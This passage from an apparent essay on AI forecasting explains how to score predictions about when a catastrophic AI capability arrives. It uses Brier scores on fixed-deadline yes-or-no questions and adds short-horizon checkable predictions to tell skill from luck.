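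To score the forecast, the forecaster turns it into yes-or-no questions with fixed deadlines, such as whether the catastrophic capability will arrive within one, three or ten years of the milestone. Suppose the milestone comes first, and two people answer the one-year question with 27 and 5 per cent. If the capability doesn't arrive within the year, their Brier scores are 0.07 and almost zero, where lower is better. If it does, their scores are 0.53 and 0.90. The more confident forecaster, who said 5 per cent, therefore scores slightly better if the capability doesn't arrive but much worse if it does.

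One interval isn't enough to tell a skilled forecaster from a lucky one. Each forecaster should therefore also publish predictions that people can check within months and on which the three models disagree, such as how long the next doubling of software efficiency will take. If a government halts training, the main forecast is void, and only the percentiles for a halt should be scored.
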